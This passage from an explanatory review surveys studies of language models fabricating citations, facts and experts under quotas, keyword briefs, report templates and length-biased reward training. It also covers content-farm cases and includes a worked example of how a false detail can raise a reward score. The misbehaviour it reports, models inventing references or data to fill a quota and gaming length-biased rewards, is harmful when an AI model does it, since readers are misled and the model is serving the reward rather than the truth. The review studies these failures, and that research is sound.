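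Another prompt told the models that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation. Across all 12 versions, 32% of answers to this prompt included any citation, down from 68% with the question alone. Unlike many of the models that Ivgi and colleagues tested, these models responded to permission to abstain, at least by citing less.

### Newer models and fixed quotas

Three studies of newer models kept the requested number of references constant. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed one reference from each of 69 medical passages and asked models to supply it. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* (Seifi and Seyfi, 2026) asked for exactly ten references on each of ten topics in neurological intensive care. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser,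 2026) asked for at least eight papers on topics from bridge engineering to gene editing. None of the models could search the web.

| Study | References requested | Lowest failure rate | Highest failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | One | 10.2% (Claude Opus 4.8) | 98.4% (Ministral 3B) |
| Seifi and Seyfi | Exactly ten | 8% (DeepSeek-V3) | 50% (Grok-4) |
| Naser | At least eight | 11.4% (GPT-5-mini) | 56.8% (Claude Haiku 4.5) |

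These figures do not show how the number of references requested affects accuracy, because the studies used different models, subjects and definitions of failure. Naser's rates include references that the databases could not confirm, and 58% of those were probably real papers with errors in their details. With a more lenient threshold, Haiku's rate falls to 22.8%. But the results from Topaz and colleagues do show that a model can invent a reference even when asked for only one.

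Two studies gave contradictory instructions. Seifi and Seyfi asked for exactly ten references and told the models not to fabricate any, yet 28.3% of the 300 references did not exist. Naser asked for at least eight papers, but only papers the model was confident existed. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano had the lowest failure rates and gave about half as many references as most other models. They may have stopped when their confidence was low, but they may also have had better recall of the literature.

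Models also invented individual details of real papers. When a reference in the study by Topaz and colleagues matched a real paper and had a working identifier, the journal was correct 97.1% of the time and the year 95.8%, but the author list only 51.7%. Typically, the model named the first author correctly and made up the rest. The scoring accepted "et al." after the first name, so the models could have shortened the list without losing credit. Models did sometimes leave details out. Seifi and Seyfi found that 54.1% of the fabricated references had no identifier, compared with 26.0% of the others.

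Claude Opus 4.8 declined to supply a reference in 52.1% of its responses, which fits its frequent refusals in PhantomFill. When it did answer, it invented the reference 21.3% of the time. A model that refuses one impossible request evidently won't always refuse another. Haiku 4.5 refused every PhantomFill form with required fields, but it declined to supply a reference only 14.9% of the time and had the highest failure rate in Naser's main analysis.

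How much a model knows about the topic also affects how much it invents. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (2025), Linardon, Jarman and colleagues had GPT-4o write literature reviews on three mental disorders. It invented 6% of the citations on major depression, but 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder, which are both less familiar subjects.

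Some newer models produce more references even without a quota. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared older and newer versions of open models on research mathematics without internet access. In all four pairs, the newer version fabricated more references per response because it cited much more. In one pair, from the Qwen family, the number rose even though the share of references that were fabricated fell from 22.2% to 14.7%. The researchers suspect that the newer models have learned to cite as if they had a search tool, and make up the references they would normally look up.

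## Do required keywords and search-optimisation briefs lead to invented claims?

A model that can produce only five real references but must supply 15 has to invent the rest or leave the list short. Keyword requirements are easier to meet, but much commercial web text starts from a search-optimisation brief, a set of instructions meant to help a page rank well in search results. Besides listing search phrases and how many times each must appear, such a brief can set a word count and prescribe the headings.

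There is little direct evidence on whether these briefs lead to invented claims. The closest experiments add keywords to mathematics, code and short factual questions, or count keywords in reports without checking facts. None varies a list of search keywords and measures the factual precision of the resulting text.

### Keywords that presuppose a fact

Suppose a website about the town of Springfield commissions the 800-word biography of the judge. The judge never worked there, and the model has no information about any award.

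| Instruction in the brief | What it takes for granted | A truthful way to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Use "award" twice | Nothing about the judge | "A court can award costs to the winning side." |
| Use "award-winning judge" five times | The judge won an award | Deny it, or write about other judges |
| Use "Springfield judge" in the first sentence | The judge worked in Springfield | Open by saying that the judge worked elsewhere |
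| Include the heading "Honours and community work" | There is something to put under it | Admit to having no information |

"Award-winning judge" is harder to use truthfully than "award" because it ordinarily presupposes, or takes for granted, that the judge has won an award. Presuppositions often remain when a sentence is negative. For example, "The judge never mentioned the award" still implies that there was an award, without identifying the winner. A model can therefore introduce an invented fact without stating it outright.

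Requiring a keyword several times adds to the pressure to invent claims. Five mentions spread evenly over 800 words are about 160 words apart. If the model has only enough facts for 200 words and uses them first, four of the five mentions fall where it has nothing else to report. A biography can say once that the judge did not win an award, but it would be absurd to say so five times.

The required position of a keyword also matters. *ConInstruct* includes templates that require keywords in a particular paragraph or sentence, in a set order, or close together. If a judge has won no awards, a model that must put "award-winning judge" in the first sentence of a biography could comply truthfully only by opening with a statement that the person is not one.

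Models often accept a false premise in a question, as the experiments with satirical news stories showed. A keyword is a weaker cue because it only hints at a premise, and the model can use the word in some other way. Findings about leading questions may therefore overstate the risk from keywords.

### Keywords taken from a correct answer

Even harmless keywords can make a model less accurate. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, had 21 models solve problems without constraints and kept the problems each model got right. They then added constraints drawn from that model's own correct answer, so the model had already solved the problem while meeting them. If the answer contained the word "total", for example, the new prompt might require that word.

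Their measure, SustainScore, is the share of these problems that the model still solves:

SustainScore = problems solved with the constraints ÷ problems solved without them

The main test imposed five constraints at once, on length, keywords, method, style and structure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest average score, 91.4%, while many models with 32 to 72 billion parameters scored between 65% and 82%.

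The researchers also tested each constraint separately on the 15 smaller models. Length and keywords did the most damage on average.

| Task | Length constraint only | Keyword constraint only |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 87.5% | 89.0% |
| Questions that require linking several facts | 70.1% | 73.2% |
| Code | 73.9% | 70.0% |
| Average | 77.2% | 77.4% |

With constraints on style, method and structure, averages ranged from 82.3% to 85.0%. The keyword category covered both words to include and words to avoid, so the figures don't isolate the effect of required keywords.

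In another test, on mathematics, eight models had to include between 1 and 16 keywords in their answers. On average, they met over 94% of the keyword requirements but solved only 84% of the problems they had solved before. Success fell most steeply over the first five keywords and then levelled off. A program that checked only for the keywords would have passed many wrong answers.

#### How much of the loss comes from the constraints?

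Any change to a prompt can make a model fail a problem it had barely solved, so some of the loss is not due to the constraints. The researchers had selected problems with a 100% success rate. To check for this effect, they reworded the mathematics problems to match the length of the constrained versions, without adding any requirements. Six models then solved between 92.6% and 97.9% of them.

| Prompt, mathematics only | Average of the six models |
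|---|---|
| Original | 100%, by selection |
| Longer wording, no constraints | 94.6% |
| Original wording with five constraints | 89.4% |
| Five constraints, with an instruction to put a correct solution first | 89.9% |

Qi and colleagues call the drop from longer wording negligible, but it is about half as large as the drop from the constraints. Subtracting it from the constraint drop leaves about five percentage points for all five constraints together. This estimate is rough because rewording changes the whole problem, while adding constraints leaves its text intact.

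Longer wording might account for more of the loss on the factual questions, where the researchers did not run this check. The smaller models had answered only 13% to 35% of these questions correctly to begin with. Some of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses, which a small change in the prompt could easily turn into errors. The 73.2% for keywords may therefore reflect shaky knowledge more than the effect of the keywords.

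The researchers examined 50 failures by hand and found two main types. In some, the model reasoned its way to a wrong answer. In others, it made no false claim but left out something the task required, such as a unit or a special case in a program, even though it had found the right solution. On mathematics problems, models that wrote out their reasoning often failed in this milder way.

In failed answers, a larger share of the model's attention went to the text of the constraints than in successful ones, and the difference grew towards the end of the answer. The constraints might cause failures by drawing attention away from the problem. It is equally possible that the model attends more to the constraints because its answer has already gone wrong.

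Qi and colleagues took their keywords from correct answers, so the keywords could not presuppose anything false and might even have served as hints. In the judge's brief, by contrast, the keyword "award-winning judge" points the model towards an error. Misleading keywords like this might do more harm, but the experiment did not include any. It also used problems with short, checkable solutions, which a model has no need to pad.

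### Can a text meet every constraint and still be wrong?

*SciMIF* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) scored correctness and compliance separately on newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It added constraints to 2,527 questions from chemistry, geography, biology, materials science and physics without changing the correct answers. A prompt might require JSON, a certain number of decimal places or capital letters.

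Whether an answer met the constraints was a poor guide to whether it was correct. Every model answered fewer than 30% of the questions correctly while meeting every constraint. About 20% of the answers were correct but broke a constraint, and for several models over 30% met every constraint but were wrong.

These proportions do not show that the constraints caused the errors. Many of the questions were hard, and the models might have got them wrong in any format. The constraints also concerned the form and method of an answer rather than search phrases.

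A test closer to marketing copy scored factual and promotional requirements side by side. For *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), researchers gave seven models, among them Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a range of constraints that included these three:

| Constraint | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Use given keywords | 88% | 99% |
| Report correct features | 93% | 100% |
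| Avoid unsubstantiated superlatives | 66% | 79% |

The models nearly always reported features correctly but often added unsupported praise, which matches the difference between confabulation and padding. A model writing a biography to a brief might be more likely to call the judge "one of the most respected legal minds of a generation" than to invent a medal. But the scores are averaged separately for each constraint, so they don't show whether texts with more keywords contained more false features or more superlatives.

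### Hundreds of keywords in one report

Keywords are among the easiest formal constraints for a model to meet. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), GPT-4o included the required keywords 98% of the time and used them the required number of times in 96% of cases, but it wrote the required number of sentences in 73%. These figures are for one instruction at a time, whereas a brief may contain dozens.

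*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) tested how many required keywords models can include in one text. Its benchmark, IFScale, asks for a professional business report that includes between 10 and 500 specified words, each in its exact form. The 500 words are those from annual reports filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission that were hardest for a small model to produce. When all 500 were required, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the 20 models tested, included 68%.

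The models mostly failed by leaving words out. They sometimes used a related form instead, such as "accountable" for "accountability", but omissions became far more common as the list grew. Most of the reports stayed coherent. The exceptions came from OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which wrote short reports. At 500 keywords, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word had to be a keyword.

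IFScale cannot show whether keywords lead to false claims. The prompt names no company and supplies no data, so the model has to make up the business it describes. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) notes that the words are random for every request and that there is no predetermined right answer. A second model judged the coherence of the reports, but no one checked whether they were true. The researchers also reran a prompt when a model refused or returned a bare list of words, which removed some of the most honest responses from the results.

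Newer models leave out far fewer keywords. Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, repeated the test in May 2026. According to *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions in one year* (2026), current models included all 500 words, so Arize expanded the vocabulary to 10,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words when given about 750, while GPT-5.5 still included 99% at 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000.

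With very long lists, GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped and responded that it could not produce the full report coherently. This is a form of abstention, but it was prompted by the size of the list rather than a lack of facts. A brief with ten keywords would be unlikely to trigger it.

As models get better at including every required keyword, they may also make more false claims, because they have to use keywords that don't fit the subject. A model that leaves out "award" fails to follow the brief, but it also avoids inventing an award. Better models may also find more truthful ways to use an awkward keyword, and neither version of IFScale can show which effect is larger.

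### Ideas that do not belong together

A keyword list can combine barely related terms. For example, a page about a property judge might have to mention cryptocurrency because many people search for it, and the model would then have to find or invent a connection.

*Triggering Hallucinations in LLMs* (Sato, 2025) tested an extreme case of such a connection. One prompt asked where to start building a theory for "a scientific prediction method by fusing the periodic table of elements with tarot divination". A comparison prompt of almost the same length expressed interest in both subjects and asked for their similarities and differences. OpenAI's o3 rated the answers from 0 (entirely factual) to 10 (pure hallucination or speculation).

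Answers to the prompt that fused the subjects scored significantly higher. DeepSeek suggested matching tarot cards to chemical elements, with The Fool as hydrogen and The World as uranium. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, went further, and an example answer scored 9. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 2 or 3 because it pointed out that science cannot test how tarot is supposed to work and presented any links as metaphors.

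Combining distant subjects was not enough to cause this. A third prompt asked about the technical factors that affect aperiodic tilings (patterns that never repeat) when they are integrated with traditional crafts, and its answers scored even lower than those to the comparison prompt. A model can say true things about tiling a craft object, but there is no scientific method of prediction based on tarot. The relevant difference may be whether the request presupposes something false, as "award-winning judge" does.

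The study is too small to establish this. It tested one misleading pair of subjects, with two or three answers per prompt, each rated five times. Sato's significance tests treated repeated ratings of the same answer as separate observations, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The prompts also asked for different things. A request for a new theory invites speculation, which the rating scale did not distinguish from false statements of fact. A keyword requirement does not necessarily force a model to connect two subjects, since it can mention them in separate paragraphs.

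### What Google asks for

Publishers set word counts and keyword frequencies largely because they believe these help a page rank. Google says in its guidance for website owners that it has no preferred word count. Its spam policies prohibit keyword stuffing, which means filling a page with search terms to manipulate its ranking. They also prohibit what Google calls scaled content abuse, which means producing many pages mainly to influence rankings and not to help readers. This rule applies whether people or AI systems write the pages.

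An ordinary brief can follow these rules. Five mentions of "award-winning judge" take up about 1% of an 800-word page, which few readers would call stuffing. The policies concern manipulation and usefulness, so they are not evidence on whether a required keyword makes a model invent claims. Google also says it has no word-count rule that would require a publisher to pad a page from 200 to 800 words.

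What Google rewards in practice can differ from its policies. *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, September 2026), published on the technology site Futurism, describes Brown Brothers Media, a company that bought established websites and filled them with AI-generated articles, many thousands a month by the reporters' count. In 2025 the company claimed more than 50 million page views a month across its network.

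Most of that traffic seemed to come from Google. Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026) reported at the end of the month, in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites*, that the network's articles often filled the top of the "For You" tab in Google News. Many were slight variations on the same story under very long, emotionally manipulative headlines. By the time of their report, the company had stopped publishing, at least temporarily.

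### Invented authors, books and experts

Brown Brothers Media published articles containing plagiarism and invented material under fake authors with fraudulent credentials. *A Highly Trafficked Space News Site Invented a Fake NASA Engineer* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the author on one of the company's sites, Space Daily, was a NASA engineer who did not exist. The case shows that a business can attract a large audience with such material, and that demand for search traffic can lead it to want far more text than its writers have to report.

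This case doesn't show that keywords or word counts made a model invent claims. The fake authors served the company's interests, so they look more like deliberate deception than like a model filling a gap. Plagiarism is also a different failure, since copied text can be true. The business also predates its use of AI, since gig workers in Vietnam, the Philippines and elsewhere in South-East Asia had produced cheap content for the company before AI could replace them, according to A.V. Club's *Read This*. Isolating the effect of a brief would require the prompts behind the articles and versions of the same articles written without the brief's requirements.

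In 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* published a summer reading list that included books that did not exist. The Mill's *the fake journalist and ai writing our news* names three of them, with their credited authors: *Hurricane Season* (Brit Bennett), *Nightshade Market* (Min Jin Lee) and *The Longest Day* (Rumaan Alam). All three are real novelists, which made the titles plausible enough to reach print.

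The list resembles the experiments in which models had to supply more entries than they knew. However, the Olympic rings have only five colours, whereas there are far more real novels than any reading list needs. Unless the request was very narrow, a shortage of real books did not force the model to invent any. A general tendency to guess, or a failure to look the titles up, would explain the errors just as well. The case does show that a finished list can pass through a newspaper's production process without anyone checking whether its entries exist.

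News articles also regularly quote experts. In June 2026, a post in Techdirt's *slop journalism* series listed five people whom a site called News-USA Today had quoted within two months as experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights organisation. None of them existed. One was quoted in an article about an Alabama family whose son was missing in Japan, a subject on which few editors would consult a digital-rights group.

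This pattern would make sense if the site's prompts required an expert quote in every article. But a model might also add one without being instructed to, because it was trained on many news articles and most of them contain quotes. The published pages are compatible with both explanations.

News coverage also favours failures. A website that used the same kind of brief and published nothing false would not make the news, so even a long list of reported failures could not show how often briefs lead to invented claims.

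## Do sources stop invented filler in reports and summaries?

A model with a search tool can look up an expert's name or a judge's award instead of relying on memory. If the model knows enough about the judge to fill 200 words and a search brings that to 500, the shortfall against the 800-word target shrinks from 600 words to 300. The model therefore runs out of facts later. Retrieval can also remove the problem entirely when the missing material exists, as supplying the call transcripts did for GPT-5.5 in PhantomFill.

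But the biography is still 300 words short, and a template can require material that no search will find. For example, it may include the heading "Interviews with colleagues" when nobody has interviewed the judge's colleagues.

### Research reports with demanding templates

Deep research agents plan a series of web searches, read the results and write a long report with citations. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) tested such agents on FINDER, a set of 100 research tasks. Seven experts had expanded short questions from an earlier benchmark into detailed briefs that specify length, format and scope. One original question asked how the need for closure, a dislike of ambiguity, affects people's acceptance of misinformation. The FINDER version requests a research paper of at least 6,000 words, with methodology and results sections and at least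 30 references from peer-reviewed journals. FINDER also has 419 checklist items that set out what the reports should contain.

From about 1,000 reports, the team developed DEFT, a classification of failures into 14 types. These were the most common, along with redundancy:

| Type of failure | Share of all failures |
|---|---|
| Invented but professional-looking content | 18.95% |
| Too little outside information gathered | 16.30% |
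| Shallow analysis | 11.09% |
| Departure from the expected style or format | 10.73% |
| Misunderstood requirements | 10.55% |
| Sources not verified | 8.72% |
| Redundant content | 2.51% |

The percentages are shares of the failures, not of the reports, so they do not mean that 19% of reports contained inventions.

Asked for about 1,500 words on three investors, with authoritative data, Kimi K2 invented a figure for one of them, Duan Yongping. It wrote that his family fund had an audited annual return of 30.2% from 2003 to 2023, although such figures are generally not public. The demand for data probably mattered more than the word count, since 1,500 words is not much for three famous investors.

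When asked to write at least 10,000 words on AI-generated content in schools, the agent OpenManus repeated the same UNESCO and OECD guidance in its methodology, results and discussion chapters. The researchers suggest the agent reused this material because it could not carry out real case studies or surveys.

When the team calculated which failures tended to occur together, invention grouped with poor retrieval, while redundancy grouped with disorganised structure and a failure to integrate sources. This supports treating confabulation and padding as different outcomes. Invention may be linked to poor retrieval because agents make up what they have not found, but a weak agent might also search badly and invent things for unrelated reasons.

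FINDER shows that invention is common in demanding reports, but it did not test length separately, so it does not show that a higher word count causes invention. Its closest test compared the expanded briefs with the original short questions. Most systems' citations were less accurate with the expanded briefs, but those briefs added requirements for length, format and references all at once.

The same briefs also produced very different results from different agents. The team converted the number of failures, E, in each broad category into a score:

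score = 100 × cos(90° × E ÷ 100)

The published scores imply that Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research had 29 content generation failures over the 100 tasks and Kimi K2 had 87. This category includes redundancy and formatting errors as well as invention. A demanding template evidently affects some agents more than others.

The counts depend partly on AI judges, which can mistake new facts for inventions. Human experts agreed well with the AI judge on the broad categories. But in a sample analysis, Gemini 2.5 Pro labeled "Obsidian Bases", a database feature of the note-taking app Obsidian, as an agent's invention. The feature is real and came out in 2025, so it was probably too recent to be in the model's training data.

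### Does an agent invent more when it keeps to the template?

*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 reports from each of two agents on tasks from the benchmark that FINDER expanded. One of its categories, "synthesis hallucination", covers content that an agent adds without adequate support when its evidence is incomplete, often to meet structural requirements.

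| Reports with each result | Open Deep Research, using GPT-5 | Step Deep Research, using Step-3.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis hallucination | 25 | 80 |
| Drift from the user's request | 51 | 7 |
| No error | 44 | 13 |

Step Deep Research rarely departed from the request but usually added unsupported content. Yu and colleagues conclude that it fabricated data to complete the required structure. Open Deep Research often stopped following the user's constraints but invented much less. These results seem to reflect a trade-off between following a template and staying within the evidence.

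Within Open Deep Research, however, reports that drifted from the request contained unsupported content more often (20 of 51) than those that did not drift (5 of 49). The two agents also used different models, and GPT-5 judged all the reports, including those it had helped to write.

*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) checked individual claims by six agents against everything the agents had retrieved. Between 10% and 15% of the claims had no support in that material. Another 7% to 21% had the wrong citation but were not invented, because something else the agent had retrieved supported them.

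These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. The researchers chose 75 of their 100 queries because two other agents had done badly on them, and altered the other 25 to make them unanswerable. The agents often failed to use relevant evidence they had already found, so better searching alone would not have prevented every failure.

### Are longer research reports less accurate?

Several benchmarks record both the length of agents' reports and the accuracy of their claims. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (Fan, Niu and colleagues, 2025) compared four commercial systems on 100 queries. It measured how often a cited source fully supported the claim and how much the paragraphs repeated one another.

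| System | Average length in tokens | Citations that fully support the claim | Freedom from repetition, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 1,245 | 56% | 3.71 |
| Qwen | 5,467 | 69% | 3.50 |
| OpenAI | 6,918 | 71% | 3.52 |
| Gemini | 9,235 | 55% | 3.15 |

The shortest and longest reports had almost the same share of supported claims. Gemini's long reports were the most repetitive and Perplexity's short ones the least, so length was more clearly associated with padding than with unsupported claims.

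*DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result in 900 reports from nine systems. DeepSeek's reports averaged 5,500 characters and Gemini's 51,800, yet nearly the same share of their statements was correct (76.4% and 76.6%). Gemini's reports still contained more wrong or unverifiable statements, about 20 per report compared with 6 for DeepSeek. In all nine systems, unverifiable statements outnumbered wrong ones.

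*MiroEval* (MiroMind Team, 2026) reports a trade-off between the number of claims and their precision across 13 systems, including the team's own. But in the published counts for the 70 text-only tasks, the correlation between the two is only about −0.2, which chance could easily produce with so few systems. OpenAI's agent, for example, made more claims than Grok (about 4,000 versus 3,000) and had higher precision (83.3% versus 63.7%).

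*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that Gemini's research agent gave 113 links per query and invented 13.3% of them, or about 15 per query. OpenAI's agent gave 41 and invented 3.5%, or between one and two per query. Eight simpler models with web search gave between 3 and 24 links per query and invented 4.8% overall. OpenAI's agent gave more links than any of these models but invented a smaller share than they did as a group. The researchers suggest that it may cite only pages it has visited, though they could not confirm this.

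In all these comparisons, the systems chose the length themselves, and they also differ in how well they search and use what they find. A longer report may reflect more material. A controlled test of a word-count target would have to give the agent the same search results each time.

### What happens when the requested summary gets longer?

Researchers can test summaries more closely because they can control both the source and the requested length. They usually measure whether a summary is faithful to its source, regardless of whether the source is true.

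Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed (2026), in *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models*, had models summarise Arabic articles with and without a 50-word limit. AI judges labelled 5.04% of the summaries written with the limit unfaithful, compared with 7.20% of those written without it. One model wrote summaries only without the limit, so some of the difference may come from that model.

In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) studied where unfaithful content appears in summaries. Four models summarized sources of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, writing short summaries of 100 to 200 words and long ones of up to 30% of the source's length. Another model scored each atomic fact in a summary from 0 to 1 for how strongly the source supported it, and the researchers averaged the scores for each fifth of the summary.

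In long summaries of Wikipedia articles by Llama 3.1 8B, the average fell from about 0.75 in the first fifth to 0.62 in the last. The decline also appeared in short summaries and in three other kinds of document, but it was steeper in long summaries. Mistral 7B was an exception, with about 0.80 in the first fifth and 0.82 in the last.

Summaries often put the main points first, so the decline might be a feature of the genre. To check this, Yang and colleagues scored human-written summaries of news articles. Their scores dipped in the middle and recovered, while Llama's fell below 0.6 at the end. The researchers also found that the final sentence in Llama's summaries received nearly four times as much attention as the first or middle one, whereas Mistral spread its attention evenly. They suggest that models go wrong when they rely more on their own text than on the source, but a contrast between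 two models is weak evidence for a cause.

Running out of facts does not explain this pattern well. A summary at most 30% as long as the article should leave many facts unused, although the model may have run out of points it identified as important. When the researchers had Llama summarise parts of a 7,000-token article separately and then merge the results, the score for the final fifth rose from 0.64 to 0.75, so the article had contained enough material for a faithful ending.

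A less prominent result in the same study suggests that the effect of summary length on faithfulness depends on the length of the source. The longest articles were eight times as long as the shortest, and the study asked Llama for summaries that grew in proportion, from 200–250 words to 1,600–2,000. On a separate measure of the whole summary, faithfulness was 83.3% for the shortest articles and 86.8% for the longest, with no steady trend between them. The experiment used different articles at each length, so differences in difficulty may have affected the scores.

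A shorter summary can also contain a larger share of errors if the task is harder. *From Single to Multi* (Belem, Maekawa and colleagues, 2024) asked five models to list what a set of documents contained on a subtopic. When the models were asked only for points that several documents shared, the lists became shorter, but the share of incorrect points rose by 10.5 percentage points for news and 4.2 for conversations. The study counted any point that was not on the reference list as a hallucination, including generic or off-topic points, so many of these errors were not invented facts.

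### When the source does not contain the answer

Models also add material when a source has little to summarise. *FaithBench* (2024) reports that some models hallucinated more on shorter passages, often by adding information that was not in the passage. Such additions can be hard to notice. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a summary can get every name right and still add a plausible cause that isn't in the source.

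Belem and colleagues tested models on documents that contained nothing on the requested subtopic, and told them to answer "No insights found" if nothing was relevant. GPT-3.5 Turbo still wrote a summary in up to 79% of cases and GPT-4o in up to 44%. Llama 3.1 70B did best, answering "No insights found" for 71% of the news sets.

The models abstained less often as the number of documents rose from 2 to 10. More documents on the same broad theme gave them more to write about but no more information on the subtopic. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may detect missing information more often. Research agents could still have the same problem, because they can collect dozens of pages on a theme without finding the one fact that a template requires.

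Retrieval can therefore keep a model from inventing details when the real ones are on record, provided the model finds and uses them. It could give the judge's biography the right year of appointment and an accurate account of the water-rights ruling. If the brief also demands an award the judge never won, the model must still choose between reporting the gap and inventing the award, even if it retrieves ten newspaper articles about the judge.

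## Do reward models and human raters favour padded answers?

A demanding brief doesn't fully explain why a model adds filler, since a model that finds no award for the judge could leave the subject out. Training may be part of the reason. Human raters and AI evaluators often prefer longer answers, a preference called verbosity bias when the longer answers are no better. Developers train models on such preferences, which pushes the models to write more even when users haven't asked them to.

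Experiments with models from 2023 show clearly that this bias lengthens answers. The evidence that it also makes them less truthful is weaker, and several newer reward models have the opposite bias.

### From comparisons to longer answers

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined length at each stage of preference training. They started with instruction-following versions of Llama-7B and used three datasets of paired answers. In WebGPT, people compared answers to general questions. In Stack, votes on a technical forum determined which answer counted as better. In RLCD, a model wrote both answers, one from a prompt asking for a helpful answer and the other from a prompt asking for an unhelpful one.

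The reward model learns from the pairs by treating the difference between two answers' scores, R₁ and R₂, as a prediction of which one wins:

P(answer 1 wins) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂))

The researchers then trained the language model to earn higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
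| Correlation between length and reward score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before training, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training, in tokens | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

In WebGPT, raters preferred the longer answer only slightly more than half the time. Yet the reward model's scores followed length closely, and the model trained on those scores more than doubled the length of its answers. Almost all of its gain in reward came from writing longer answers.

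The bias grew because the reward models could barely distinguish between the two answers in most pairs. The pairs they were confident about mostly fitted the rule that longer is better, and most of their confident mistakes also followed that rule. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, suggest a more general reason. A single score cannot capture everything people value in an answer, so features that are easy to measure, such as length, tend to dominate it. These features are also easier for a model to produce than better reasoning.

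Singhal and colleagues removed preference pairs from the training data until longer answers were preferred no more often than shorter ones. This worked well for Stack, where the trained model's answers became shorter than before training and AI judges preferred them to those from standard training 57% of the time. For WebGPT, the resulting reward model was right on only 52.6% of pairs, close to chance. For RLCD, the correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

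The researchers also replaced the reward model with a formula that ignored content:

reward = 1 − |length ÷ L − 1|

The reward is highest at a target length L, set between 120 and 250 tokens. AI judges then compared each trained model's answers with the original model's.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training with the normal reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Training with the length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |
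| No training, choosing the longest of eight answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

Training for length alone reproduced nearly all of the improvement. The judges may have favoured longer text, but they did not simply choose the longest. On WebGPT, the model trained for length averaged 118 tokens and did better than picking the longest of eight answers, which averaged 141. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving away from the original behaviour ruled out repetition, so the model had to become more descriptive to reach the target length. They did not check whether the added description was true.

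### When does a doubtful sentence raise the reward?

Suppose a reward model scores the judge's biography as quality plus 0.01 points per word. The language model could add a 20-word sentence about a medal, which would earn 0.2 points for length. Raters also give 0.2 points for the extra detail unless they notice that it is false, in which case they withhold the credit and deduct a full point. If p is the chance that the claim is true and d is the share of false claims that raters notice, the expected change in reward is:

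0.2 + 0.2 − 1.2 × (1 − p) × d

The sentence raises the expected reward whenever this is positive. Without the length bonus, the first 0.2 disappears.

| False claims that raters notice | Chance of being true needed without the length bonus | Chance needed with the length bonus |
|---|---|---|
| All | 83% | 67% |
| Half | 67% | 33% |
| A quarter | 33% | None |

In the last case, even a sentence that is certainly false would raise the reward.

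An empty sentence about the importance of judges would earn the same 0.2-point length bonus as the invented medal, with no risk of a deduction. The invented medal is the better choice only if the credit for detail outweighs the risk of being caught, which is the condition in the middle column. Raters who like detail and rarely check it would favour invented specifics over harmless generalities.

Training can turn a small reward bonus into a strong tendency. By the reward model's formula, a bonus of 0.2 means that raters choose the longer answer only 55% of the time. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula for the ideal result of training, which multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(difference in reward ÷ β), where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. With β at 0.04, the value in the main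 experiments by Singhal and colleagues, a difference of 0.2 multiplies the odds by about 148. A model that originally stopped ten times as often as it added the extra sentence would end up adding it about 15 times as often as it stopped. Real training usually ends well short of this ideal.

If a user asks for exactly 800 words, every answer of that length earns the same length bonus. But the bonus puts a reply at a large disadvantage if it gives 200 words of known facts and then says the model has no more. Preference training could therefore make a model less likely to miss a length target, even though the raters never saw a prompt that set one.

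### Do people prefer long answers with errors?

In *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023), raters preferred longer answers with serious mistakes to short correct ones. Wu and Aji had GPT-4 write answers to 40 general questions, varying their length and the number and severity of their errors. Minor errors were mostly invented names or wrong numbers. For a question about stress, the major errors included advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day and to practise "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

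A total of 377 crowd workers compared the answers in pairs, as did GPT-4 and Claude-1. The study's 20 "experts", who had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged a sample of 200 pairs. The researchers converted the results to Elo ratings, as used in chess, where a higher number means more wins.

| Answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
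| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Several minor errors, about 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
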